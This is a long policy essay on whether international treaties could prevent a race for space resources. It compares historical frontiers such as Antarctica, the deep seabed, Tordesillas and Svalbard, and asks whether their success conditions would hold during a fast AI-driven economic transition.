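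Governments could instead limit how much they promise. If the winner in the 10,000-unit example agreed only to leave the loser 1,000, the gamble would be worth 3,000 units to each power instead of 100, assuming even odds and logarithmic utility. That is more than half of the 5,000 each would get from an even split, and a winner that later regretted the promise would have given up 1,000 units instead of 5,000.

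Agreeing before anyone knows who will benefit doesn't help if the winner later breaks its promise. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, which summarizes the same argument, saying that stronger parties have often broken their promises in the past.

Moorhouse's basic case for such agreements is that everyone who signs expects to benefit and nobody else is hurt. That may not be true of a frontier, because two powers that divide it can shut out countries that might have reached it later. At even odds, each power in his example would accept as little as just over 100 units, so the two could leave nearly 9,800 for the rest of the world. But they have no reason in the model to offer it, so other countries would have to bargain for a share while the powers still needed their cooperation.

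## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures

Uncertainty over who will benefit is one of several conditions that might explain why states raced for Africa and held back elsewhere. The table compares five frontiers on eight such conditions as they stood when states made the rules. Rivals can deny each other success if a claimant cannot keep them out or secure its title without their consent. A rule rewards presence if a state improves its title by arriving early or staying. Many of the entries are judgements that another reader might make differently.

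| Condition | Africa | Antarctica | Deep seabed | Arctic shelf | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low near-term value | Partly | Yes | No, states expected rich mines | Mostly | Yes |
| Uncertainty over winners | Partly | Partly | Little | Little | Yes |
| Few capable states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, two |
| Rivals able to deny each other success | Seldom | Yes | Partly, by disputing title | Yes, by objecting | Yes |
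| Observable conduct | Poor | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Rule that does not reward presence | No | Yes, for land | Yes, for territory | Yes | Yes, for title |
| Leading state willing to hold back | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Other issues to trade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Result | Race until almost all was taken | No new claims | No territorial claims, mining in dispute | Orderly claims, boundaries unsettled | No claims, ownership of ice unsettled |

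Having few states able to take territory, and other issues for them to trade, cannot explain why some treaties succeeded and others failed, because Africa had both conditions. Only a handful of European powers could take land there, and trading claims helped them divide the continent.

States agreed on the seabed and the Arctic shelf even though it was fairly clear who would gain. They also agreed on the seabed even though it was not low in value, but most industrial states joined only after the concessions of 1994. The other four conditions were weak or absent in Africa and at least partly present in every other case, so we cannot tell from the table alone which of them mattered.

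### Why Rabitz expects a space regime to fail

Rabitz uses a shorter list of conditions (situation structure, leadership and issue linkage) to judge whether states could agree to treat space resources as the common heritage of mankind. He assumes that such a regime would need as many members as possible, so that the countries that mine share with those that cannot, and precise, binding duties, because miners would be tempted to cheat.

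Situation structure is the pattern of gains and losses that states face. Game theorists contrast the prisoner's dilemma with the "battle of the sexes", in which everyone wants a common rule but each prefers a different one. Suppose one rule for landing near a lunar base gives two states 6 and 4, another gives them 4 and 6, and having no common rule gives them 1 each. They may argue for years over which rule to adopt, but neither gains by breaking it once they have agreed. Rabitz thinks sharing the proceeds of mining is much harder, since the miner loses by sharing. Sharing scientific data is an exception, because a country that shares data still has them.

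Rabitz argues that a leader must want something that serves others as well as itself and be able to get them to follow, through economic power, example or skilled diplomacy. The United States has the power but has used it to promote the Artemis Accords instead. Russia has said it would consider sharing benefits, but its relations with other countries make it an unlikely leader. China speaks up for countries without space programmes, though Rabitz doubts this will last as China's own stake in lunar resources grows.

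Issue linkage means conceding on one issue in return for a gain on another. The UN's space committee also discusses debris, traffic, space weather and nuclear power sources, but Rabitz sees nothing there that would clearly compensate the space powers for lost mining income. A bigger bargain would have to include issues on Earth, and he calls the prospects for that highly speculative.

He finds all three factors favourable in the Antarctic minerals talks, which had uncertain stakes, Australian leadership and a package of other environmental rules. The seabed talks had a bad structure, but they also had skilled negotiators and a very broad agenda. Space resources have none of these advantages, so he concludes that a common heritage regime for them is "highly implausible". He thinks voluntary guidelines for companies would be easier to agree on but less effective.

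### Replies to Rabitz

Rabitz's seabed case is a reason for caution about his conclusion, because most industrial states eventually joined UNCLOS despite the bad structure. But they joined on much softer terms, and the treaty offered them other benefits. The seabed is therefore a precedent for a weaker regime that takes a long time to build.

The lack of a leader today is also weak evidence about the future. Levy and colleagues report that recent studies give little support to the theory that a dominant state must create a regime. Individuals often matter at turning points, by putting a state's power behind a proposal, supplying ideas or brokering the deal. Arvid Pardo of Malta supplied ideas for the seabed and Julio Escudero of Chile did so for Antarctica, but a survey of which governments were able and willing to lead would probably have missed both.

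The most damaging objection to Rabitz is that the standard is very demanding. Hasin (2021), in *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources*, had already criticised proposals for comprehensive regimes for ignoring how much participants differ in incentives, goals and capabilities, and argued that the rules should evolve instead. A McGill University thesis, *The Big Bang of Space Governance*, suggests a separate centre of governance for each resource or area. *The commons institution of Antarctica*, which treats the Antarctic system as a guide for space, likewise places less importance on a regime's form than on whether it serves the states that drive it.

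A smaller agreement might limit the size of safety zones around lunar mines without sharing any revenue. Before anyone has a mine, each space power could gain from such a limit, because it might arrive second. This bargaining problem is much closer to the battle of the sexes game. Rabitz himself expects a deal to be easier while commercial stakes are small.

The drawback is unfairness, since a rule that only keeps miners from interfering with each other does little for countries without rockets. Rabitz's argument probably holds for a regime that makes the space powers share their income, but it is much weaker against an agreement that only stops them from excluding each other.

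### The Treaty of Tordesillas

In 1494 Spain and Portugal tried to avoid a race by dividing the frontier between them. *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494* set a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Newly found lands west of it would belong to Spain, and those east of it to Portugal. Each country agreed not to send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer, and to surrender immediately any land its ships found on the other side.

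Under the Treaty of Tordesillas, neither Spain nor Portugal could gain title against the other by reaching a place first. The agreement held fairly well, although the two countries never made the joint voyage that was supposed to fix the line between their claims. Cartwright notes in *Treaty of Tordesillas* that it came under full strain when Spain found a route to Asia across the Pacific. Both countries then claimed the Moluccas, the small islands where the world's cloves grew. In 1529 Spain gave up its claim in return for 350,000 ducats from Portugal.

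Other countries had not agreed to the division and gained nothing from it. According to *Jacques Cartier (1534-1542)*, a history from the French national library (BnF), the French king Francis I joked that the sun shone for him as much as for others, and asked to learn how the world had been divided. He sent Giovanni da Verrazano to explore the coast of North America in 1524 and Jacques Cartier ten years later. England and the Netherlands did not accept the division either. The peoples who lived on these lands had no part in it, and by 1533 Spain had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires.

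When Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, few other states could cross the ocean to take land. More soon could, and the treaty gave them nothing. The Antarctic Treaty let later arrivals such as Poland and India join and earn a vote. Having few capable states therefore helps a treaty hold only until others catch up, unless the newcomers have a reason to accept the rules.

### The Svalbard Treaty

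Svalbard, a group of Arctic islands north of Norway, belonged to no state until 1920, although companies from several countries mined coal there. In 1910, Norway, Sweden and Russia proposed to leave it without an owner and govern it through a joint commission (Jensen 2020, *The Svalbard Treaty and Norwegian Sovereignty*). Germany wanted more influence, which Russia opposed, and the United States disliked a system run by the three neighbours. Three conferences failed to reach an agreement, and the First World War prevented a fourth.

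In 1919 Norway asked the Paris Peace Conference for sovereignty over Svalbard. According to the Norwegian parliament's account, *The Svalbard Treaty*, the commission that considered the request dropped a proposal for Norway to govern the islands on behalf of the international community and unanimously chose Norwegian sovereignty with conditions.

Under *The Svalbard Treaty* (1920), the islands belong to Norway, but citizens of every member state may fish, hunt, mine and trade there on equal terms with Norwegians. Norway must spend the taxes it collects there on the islands. It may charge at most 1 per cent on exported minerals, and may not build a naval base or fortifications there.

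Separating ownership from use removes most of the reason to race, because the owner pays for its claim without keeping anyone out. The United States would have been in this position in Antarctica. Norway spends far more on Svalbard than it earns there, which Jensen attributes to security and environmental protection.

Restraint by stronger states explains the Svalbard agreement better than low value or uncertainty does. Companies were already mining there, and everyone could see who would own the islands. The Arctic Institute's *Non-State Actors in the Arctic* (2019) reports that a British mining entrepreneur lobbied his government to consider annexing Svalbard, but the government took no action. A bill to allow an American claim failed for fear of international repercussions. The American coal company that had lobbied against Norwegian sovereignty sold its land claims in 1916, so the United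 States no longer had a business there to protect.

Chance also played a part. Levy and colleagues point out that the First World War halted the talks for six years and led to a settlement radically different from the proposals of 1914. Nobody would have predicted that settlement from a list of conditions drawn up before the war.

The treaty is still in force, but its members disagree about whether equal rights extend to the waters and seabed beyond the islands' territorial sea. In August 2025 Russia accused Norway of restricting Russian economic and scientific work there, according to NU Political Review's *When Ice Melts Faster Than Law*.

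### How much seven cases can prove

Seven cases are too few to test eight conditions. Suppose that none of the eight had any effect, and that a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case. Any one condition would then have a 1 in 32 chance of matching the outcome in all five original cases, and the chance that at least one of the eight would do so is about 22 per cent. Adding Tordesillas and Svalbard cuts this to about 6 per cent, but the real risk of a false match is higher because entries such as "partly" can be counted as either present or absent to fit the outcome.

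The four successes are also not fully independent. The United States and the Soviet Union were central to the talks on both Antarctica and the Moon, which took place within ten years of each other, and the drafts for the Outer Space Treaty borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty. The rules for the deep seabed and the Arctic shelf are in the same convention, so the four successes are closer to two independent cases. Antarctica and the Moon both combined low value with superpower restraint, which makes the effects of these two conditions very hard to separate. Restraint is also hard to observe except through a state's decision to sign and comply, so calling it a cause comes close to restating the result.

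States may also sign treaties only where no race is coming. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually keep their agreements with little enforcement, but argued that this may be because most agreements require little. Suppose a race is about to begin on five of ten frontiers, and states sign treaties only for the other five. The five frontiers without treaties will be the only ones taken, even if the treaties have no effect.

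Evidence from before the signing can help answer this objection. It is strong for Antarctica, given the clash at Hope Bay and the American plan of 1957, and weaker for the seabed. There is little sign that either superpower was close to making a claim on the Moon. Antarctica is therefore better evidence that a treaty can stop a race, even though the Moon is the more obvious precedent for the rest of space.

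### Necessary and helpful conditions

Two conditions look necessary for an agreement to last. One is a rule that a state cannot improve its title by arriving early. Every lasting agreement examined here had such a rule for territory, and the Berlin Act did not. The two-state game also gives a reason the rule should matter, so we can be fairly confident in this condition.

The agreement must also be acceptable to every state that can take the frontier, including states that gain the ability later. Tordesillas failed because it did not meet this condition, and the American seabed licences show that UNCLOS has the same weakness. This conclusion warrants moderate confidence because the evidence comes mostly from these two cases.

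Low territorial value, uncertainty about who would win a race, and observable conduct seem helpful but not necessary, since for each one, at least one agreement worked without it. Having one may make up for lacking another. Rivals' ability to deny each other success is probably more important, because it gives a state a reason to hold back even if it trusts nobody. But Britain and Norway kept to their line in the North Sea without relying on it. Nearly all the frontiers involved few capable states, and those states had other issues to bargain over, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a small number of rivals or the chance to trade other issues is necessary.

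Treaties face the hardest test when a place is very valuable and the first to arrive can physically keep others out, as might happen with the best lunar ice. The closest precedent is the Moluccas, tiny and extremely profitable islands where Portugal had built a fort by 1523. Spain and Portugal settled their dispute with money, but the Dutch, who had never agreed to the division, conquered the islands between 1605 and 1611.

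## Whether the conditions would hold during a fast AI transition

A fast AI transition, in which AI compresses decades of technological and industrial change into a few years, could make much of the solar system resemble the Moluccas. Countries would have to keep an agreement about places that were quickly becoming more valuable, while the balance of power between governments was also changing.

### A century of progress in a decade

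Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out this scenario for Forethought in March 2025. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimated that the amount of research AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year. Each year, companies had 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and got about ten times as much work from each unit. Once AI matches human researchers, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

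Research effort has diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to rise at least 600-fold in ten years to produce the progress that would take a century at the recent pace. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative case, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

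Industrial growth would follow. If robots could do nearly all physical work, they could build more robots and power stations, and output might double every few years or even every few months. Earth has room for a lot of this growth. People use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and could use 100 times as much by covering less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts with solar collectors.

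The Sun emits more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so an actor that collected most of it could outgrow all others without attacking anyone or making them poorer. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) says the default rule may well be "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes the resources first holds them indefinitely.

### Reasons to doubt it

Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth significantly. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, through electrification and the arrival of computers, and a sceptic can reasonably expect AI to continue that trend. Davidson replies that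 growth in total world output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, so the steady rate may not last.

The scenario is less convincing for space than for research as a whole. A century of progress in a decade is an average across fields, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields with slow or expensive experiments. By late 2026 AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which fits their forecast. Those results are much weaker evidence for fast progress in rocketry and mining, where engineers have to build, test and repair equipment. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself, on Earth or in space.

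But companies could start using space heavily before such factories exist. According to 80,000 Hours, SpaceX aims to cut launch costs to about $10 a kilogram, less than a hundredth of the Falcon Heavy's price. Google is working on Project Suncatcher, which would put AI computers on solar-powered satellites, and Elon Musk has discussed building thousands of similar satellites. These satellites would use only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, but they would make orbital sunlight commercially useful without anyone mining the Moon.

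A government that saw only a one-in-ten chance of such a decade would still have reason to ask whether its agreements could survive it.

### Value that nobody else has to recognise

Several of the historical agreements were easier to reach because the territory had little near-term value, and a fast transition would shorten the period in which this is true of space. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach 100 times today's level in less than seven years. Until then, companies might often find it cheaper to build on Earth. Governments could therefore foresee the value of space before anyone had taken much of it. That would be a good time to reach an agreement, but it might last only a few years.

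The effect of non-recognition also depends on how owners use a resource. Refusing to recognise a claim is effective against a miner selling lunar ice or seabed nickel, who needs buyers and lenders. It works poorly against a company that collects sunlight in orbit to run its own computers, because its customers buy only the results of the computing. If non-recognition cost the company a tenth of its profit, the claim would keep 90 per cent of its value. That is above the 80 per cent threshold at which a state in the two-state game should make a claim regardless of what its rival does.

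Other countries would need a different penalty, and they could restrict the supply of computer chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in making advanced chips, and new factories take a long time to build. Forethought expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in the transition. They could make supplies conditional on restraint in space, but only until the leader's robots could build replacement factories.

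### Who would lead, and who could compete

In Moorhouse's bargaining example, two powers gain most from a deal while each still has a good chance of winning. In a fast transition, that uncertainty could end abruptly. Tom Davidson of Forethought uses a growth formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts at size 1.2, growing at 6 per cent a year, and its rival starts at size 1, growing at 5 per cent, the leader is 1.5 times as large after ten years, three times as large after 15 and six times as large after 16. The weaker government could spend more than a decade hoping to catch up, then lose almost any chance of doing so within a year or two.

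Trade and copying would slow this down. Davidson argues that a leader with less than half of world output could not outgrow the other countries if they traded among themselves. They could also copy its technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so he expects American AI to direct production abroad, which would spread the new machines widely from the start. A reader commenting on the same Forethought essay objects that spying and copying happen at human speed. If the leader were advancing 100 times faster than normal, a rival that needed two years to copy an invention would be two centuries of normal progress behind.

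Companies might also compete with states. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He expects capital to double only about once a year when AI first reaches human level, so he thought this outcome unlikely. He later found it more plausible if AI first improved itself much further. A company could weaken a space treaty long before it had more capital than the rest of the world. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for supervising their companies, and a government that depended on one company for its AI, its rockets and much of its tax revenue might be unable to overrule it.

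The number of actors able to take resources in space could rise at first, as launches became cheaper, and then fall if one or two pulled far ahead. While the number was rising, a deal between only the United States and China would be vulnerable to newcomers, as the Treaty of Tordesillas was. If one or two actors then pulled far ahead, the others would have little left to bargain with.

### Whether rivals could still stop each other

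The Soviet Union could ignore an American claim in Antarctica and build wherever it liked, but a state that had fallen far behind in AI might not have that option. In a RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated thousands of 20-year contests between a leading and a following bloc. The two converged in about a fifth of them. The leader ended with at least 100 times the follower's income in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of its head start and how quickly capital adjusted. These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma used very wide ranges for inputs that nobody can yet measure, and the model leaves out space.

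Sytsma then tested what happened if the follower acted once the leader had five times its income. When AI did not speed up its own improvement, a strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the contests that would otherwise have reached one. When it did, the same package worked in only 12 per cent. The first figure comes from only about 80 contests, but the difference is large. In the most extreme scenarios, a rival would have to act while the lead still looked modest.

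States already have ways to deny each other success in space. Satellites are hard to repair, and 80,000 Hours reports that India, China, the United States and Russia are developing means to disable them. But some satellites warn of missile launches, and a government that lost them might think a nuclear attack had begun. Disabling satellites is therefore a much more dangerous way to deny a rival success than building a research station on land it claims.

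Verification would also become harder as industry moved away from Earth. Rocket launches are difficult to hide, but telescopes on Earth cannot see an asteroid on the far side of the Sun, and an inspector might need months to reach it. The decisive advantage might also come from software inside a guarded data centre. AI could help by searching images for undeclared activity, or by inspecting a secret site and reporting only whether it complied. Forethought suggests AI negotiators that could see both sides' secrets, report an agreed deal and forget the rest, though each side would first have to trust that the system would forget.

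### Talks that take years

If technology advanced at ten times its normal speed, the processes that produced and applied the earlier agreements would span far more change.

| Process | Actual length | Technological change at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59 | 18 months | 15 years |
| Ratifying it, 1959–61 | 18 months | 15 years |
| UNCLOS conference, 1973–82 | 9 years | 90 years |
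| Notice to leave the Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | 10 years |
| Russia's main Arctic shelf application, 2001–23 | 21 years | 210 years |

The UNCLOS negotiations took nine years, from 1973 to 1982. If technology had advanced ten times as fast during that period, the delegates would have started with the technology of 1973 and finished with that of 2063. They would have had to finish in less than eleven months to keep the change to nine years' worth of progress.

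Technology would advance faster, but people would still think and deliberate at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to a century of normal technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions, later wrote that if they had been made in 24 hours, the result would have been "filled with far more risks".

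This is a strong argument for negotiating before the transition, but governments have made little progress. Forethought expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. That now looks optimistic, since the UN working group on space resources will only recommend principles by then, and the American and Chinese lunar programmes have separate rules. In August 2025 Forethought called a joint AI project with China "extremely politically infeasible" in the political climate then. It added that hostile countries can become partners, as Egypt and Israel did in the late 1970s. Cold War rivals agreed on Antarctica without becoming friends, but they first spent a decade rejecting other plans.

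### Keeping a promise when breaking it could win

No higher authority can force the strongest states to keep their agreements. They usually do so because they want cooperation later or fear sanctions, but a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might have neither reason. Moorhouse considers several remedies in his work for Forethought.

The most familiar arrangement is balanced growth, in which the powers expand at matching rates and answer small breaches with small reprisals. It requires each side to see what the other is doing and to care about future gains. It fails if a single breach can be decisive.

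Suppose two powers play the two-state game repeatedly. Each round represents a year of technological change at the normal pace, and each power values a payoff in the next round at 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Permanent restraint brings 5 a round, worth 50 in total after discounting. A power that starts claiming gets 7 a round until its rival responds and 2 a round afterwards.

| When the rival responds | Total value of cheating | Better than restraint (50)? |
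|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 25 | No |
| After 5 rounds | 40 | No |
| After 10 rounds | 53 | Yes |
| Never | 70 | Yes |

If events moved ten times faster than normal, ten rounds that now take a year each would pass in one year. An annual inspection that deters cheating today could therefore fail to deter it during a fast transition, even if nobody gained a decisive advantage.

The powers could also deliberately keep each other vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences so that neither could attack without risking retaliation. A similar rule in space might leave each side able to disable the other's solar collectors. This would make breaking the treaty less attractive but could make an accident or a false alarm more damaging.

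Moorhouse also suggests that each power could install AI systems that would enforce the deal against their own builder, or retaliate if the other side broke it. Each would have to verify that the other's systems would act as promised, which brings back the inspection problem. The powers could instead build a joint military force under AI control. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is no agreed way to make advanced AI reliably follow its intended goals, so this option depends on progress that has not yet happened. The questions that exposed Leopold's association would also apply, including who could inspect the force and who could shut it down.

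Shared ownership is more familiar. Britain and Norway developed the Frigg gas field as a single unit, and European states merged their trade policies partly to make war among themselves less likely. If the United States and China jointly owned the main power stations in orbit, neither could easily expand its share in secret. They would have to start early, though, because a country that was far ahead would have little reason to share ownership. Moorhouse is unsure whether enforcement would work but is more hopeful than not, and his hope is most plausible while the powers are still roughly equal.

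An agreement can also fail because the world changes so much that its terms stop making sense. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, draws on contract law to address this problem. Someone who rents a neon sign before a wartime blackout still has a contract, but the sign is useless to them. With AI, the parties may not be able to list the changes they should plan for. O'Keefe mainly advises them to agree now to be bound by certain later decisions, and to limit those decisions in advance. The parties could promise to renegotiate after specified events, adopt a broad standard such as "reasonable use", or let an arbitrator settle what the terms require.

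A space treaty could, for example, guarantee every country a minimum share of the benefits and let a later body decide what counts as a resource. This would preserve the treaty's purpose when its wording went out of date. But it would not make the winner of a race comply, and a powerful state could exploit vague wording. Arbitration also requires consent, which great powers often withhold, as the Soviet Union did in the Antarctic talks.

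### What a space agreement might contain

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty is the obvious model for a freeze. The Outer Space Treaty already bars national claims, so a new freeze would add most by restricting use, including large safety zones and collectors that crowd out those of others. Forethought suggests banning the use of certain types or quantities of space resources, or requiring multilateral approval first. Governments knew of little wealth to give up in Antarctica in 1959, but a total ban on using space could make them forgo a great deal. A limit on how much each country may take without approval is therefore more realistic than a complete freeze.

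Such a limit could take effect only when it was needed. Both Forethought essays that propose this suggest that restrictions might begin when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments may find it easier to accept a rule that does not restrict them yet. The krill fishery's trigger level is a precedent, and boats stopped fishing almost on time when the catch reached it.

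The space economy would need a careful definition. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion, together nearly 0.4 per cent of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Most of this has nothing to do with taking resources beyond Earth, so ordinary satellite businesses could trigger the restrictions by themselves. Annual figures could also come too late. If space industry doubled every month while Earth's economy stood still, it would grow from 1 per cent of Earth's economy to more than all of it in seven months. A trigger based on the power collected in space or the mass sent beyond Earth's orbit would be quicker to check.

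Expiry dates make it easier for states to sign a treaty when the future is unclear. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested this on a random sample of international agreements and found that states limit an agreement's duration more often when uncertainty is high and they dislike risk. Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

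An expiry date that is sensible today could be far too late in a fast transition, when 20 years might bring two centuries of change. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire once a certain amount of computing has been done. A limit with an expiry date can also lapse because governments can't agree to renew it, as one of the krill rules did. It would be safer to put expiry dates on permissions, such as licences to use the best orbits, and to keep limits in force until governments agree on a replacement.

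Fixing shares in advance would remove more of the reason to race than a temporary limit would. Tordesillas did this for two countries and left out the rest, so a better version would reserve a share for everyone else, as the ISA does with seabed sites. States could divide the energy each may collect rather than space itself, where boundaries would be hard to draw because objects keep moving. They could also auction the rights. Forethought recounts that people took the first serious proposal to auction radio frequencies as a joke, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million and later ones raised tens of billions. An auction of sunlight would need a seller that every major power accepted, and would favour whoever was richest at the time.

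Missions beyond the solar system are the easiest to regulate early, because nobody is ready to send one to settle another star. Forethought proposes requiring international agreement for such missions, possibly with an exception for verified scientific work. The closest precedent is the Outer Space Treaty's early ban on lunar claims. 80,000 Hours argues that governments care so little about gains in the distant future that they may use votes on them to signal goodwill, though it admits that this is not obviously what happens in practice.

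The rule would be hard to enforce once someone controlled a lot of solar power. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes to other galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. An actor with a thousandth of the Sun's output could therefore supply that energy in less than a day, and nobody could call the probes back. Limiting how much power any one actor may collect would help protect the rule.

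### If power on Earth decides first

An actor that already dominated Earth could ignore any space treaty. This is a serious objection because, as Davidson argues in work for Forethought, a country might outgrow the rest of the world before it used space on a large scale. In that case, work on AI, trade and military power would matter more than work on space law.

The objection is weaker if the lead on Earth would otherwise be temporary. Suppose a country briefly has 90 per cent of world output because it is ahead in technology. As it approaches the limits of what technology can do, the others catch up. If the country has meanwhile taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, it keeps its lead even after they have the same machines. A space agreement could prevent the lead from lasting without having to stop the country from getting ahead.

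An agreement could also make the contest on Earth less intense, because the winner would gain less. But this would work only if the competitors believed the winner would keep the agreement.

### If early rules lock in mistakes

A space treaty could contain a much larger mistake than the production limits in the 1982 seabed rules, because its negotiators would have to guess which resources matter and who deserves a share. Forethought asks whether future generations or digital minds should have a share, and has no good answer. Thomas Jefferson thought no generation should bind the next, and wrote that every law naturally expires after 19 years.

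This is a good reason to avoid a detailed and permanent division of the solar system, but it doesn't justify having no rules, because "seizers keepers" could be just as permanent without anyone having chosen it. Governments could cap the share of future resources that early deals may commit. Forethought gives 10 per cent as an example of a cap on individuals. If states applied the same cap to themselves, a bad early bargain would leave at least 90 per cent for people who knew more later.

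### If AI speeds up diplomacy too

The timing calculation assumes that technology accelerates and negotiation does not. AI might speed up negotiation too, by finding deals that human diplomats would miss. Toda Peace Institute's *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations* describes a simulation in which the parties gave their preferences privately and an algorithm searched for policy packages that would leave some better off and none worse off. A space agreement could involve hundreds of possible trades among launch sites, orbits, chips and shares of energy, so a similar search could save months.

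A shock might also make governments more willing to act. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that a sense of crisis can make otherwise unrealistic proposals more acceptable, and cites the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy. Those plans were far more ambitious than other serious proposals of their day, but governments never adopted them.

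Other steps are often harder than finding a deal. Members of CCAMLR know what a krill compromise would look like but disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Rivals would also have their own AI advisers, and could use them to look for loopholes as well as common ground. Legislatures would still have to approve a treaty, and they might distrust terms that only an AI had time to read. The twelve original parties to the Antarctic Treaty took as long to ratify it as to negotiate it, although it is only a few pages long.
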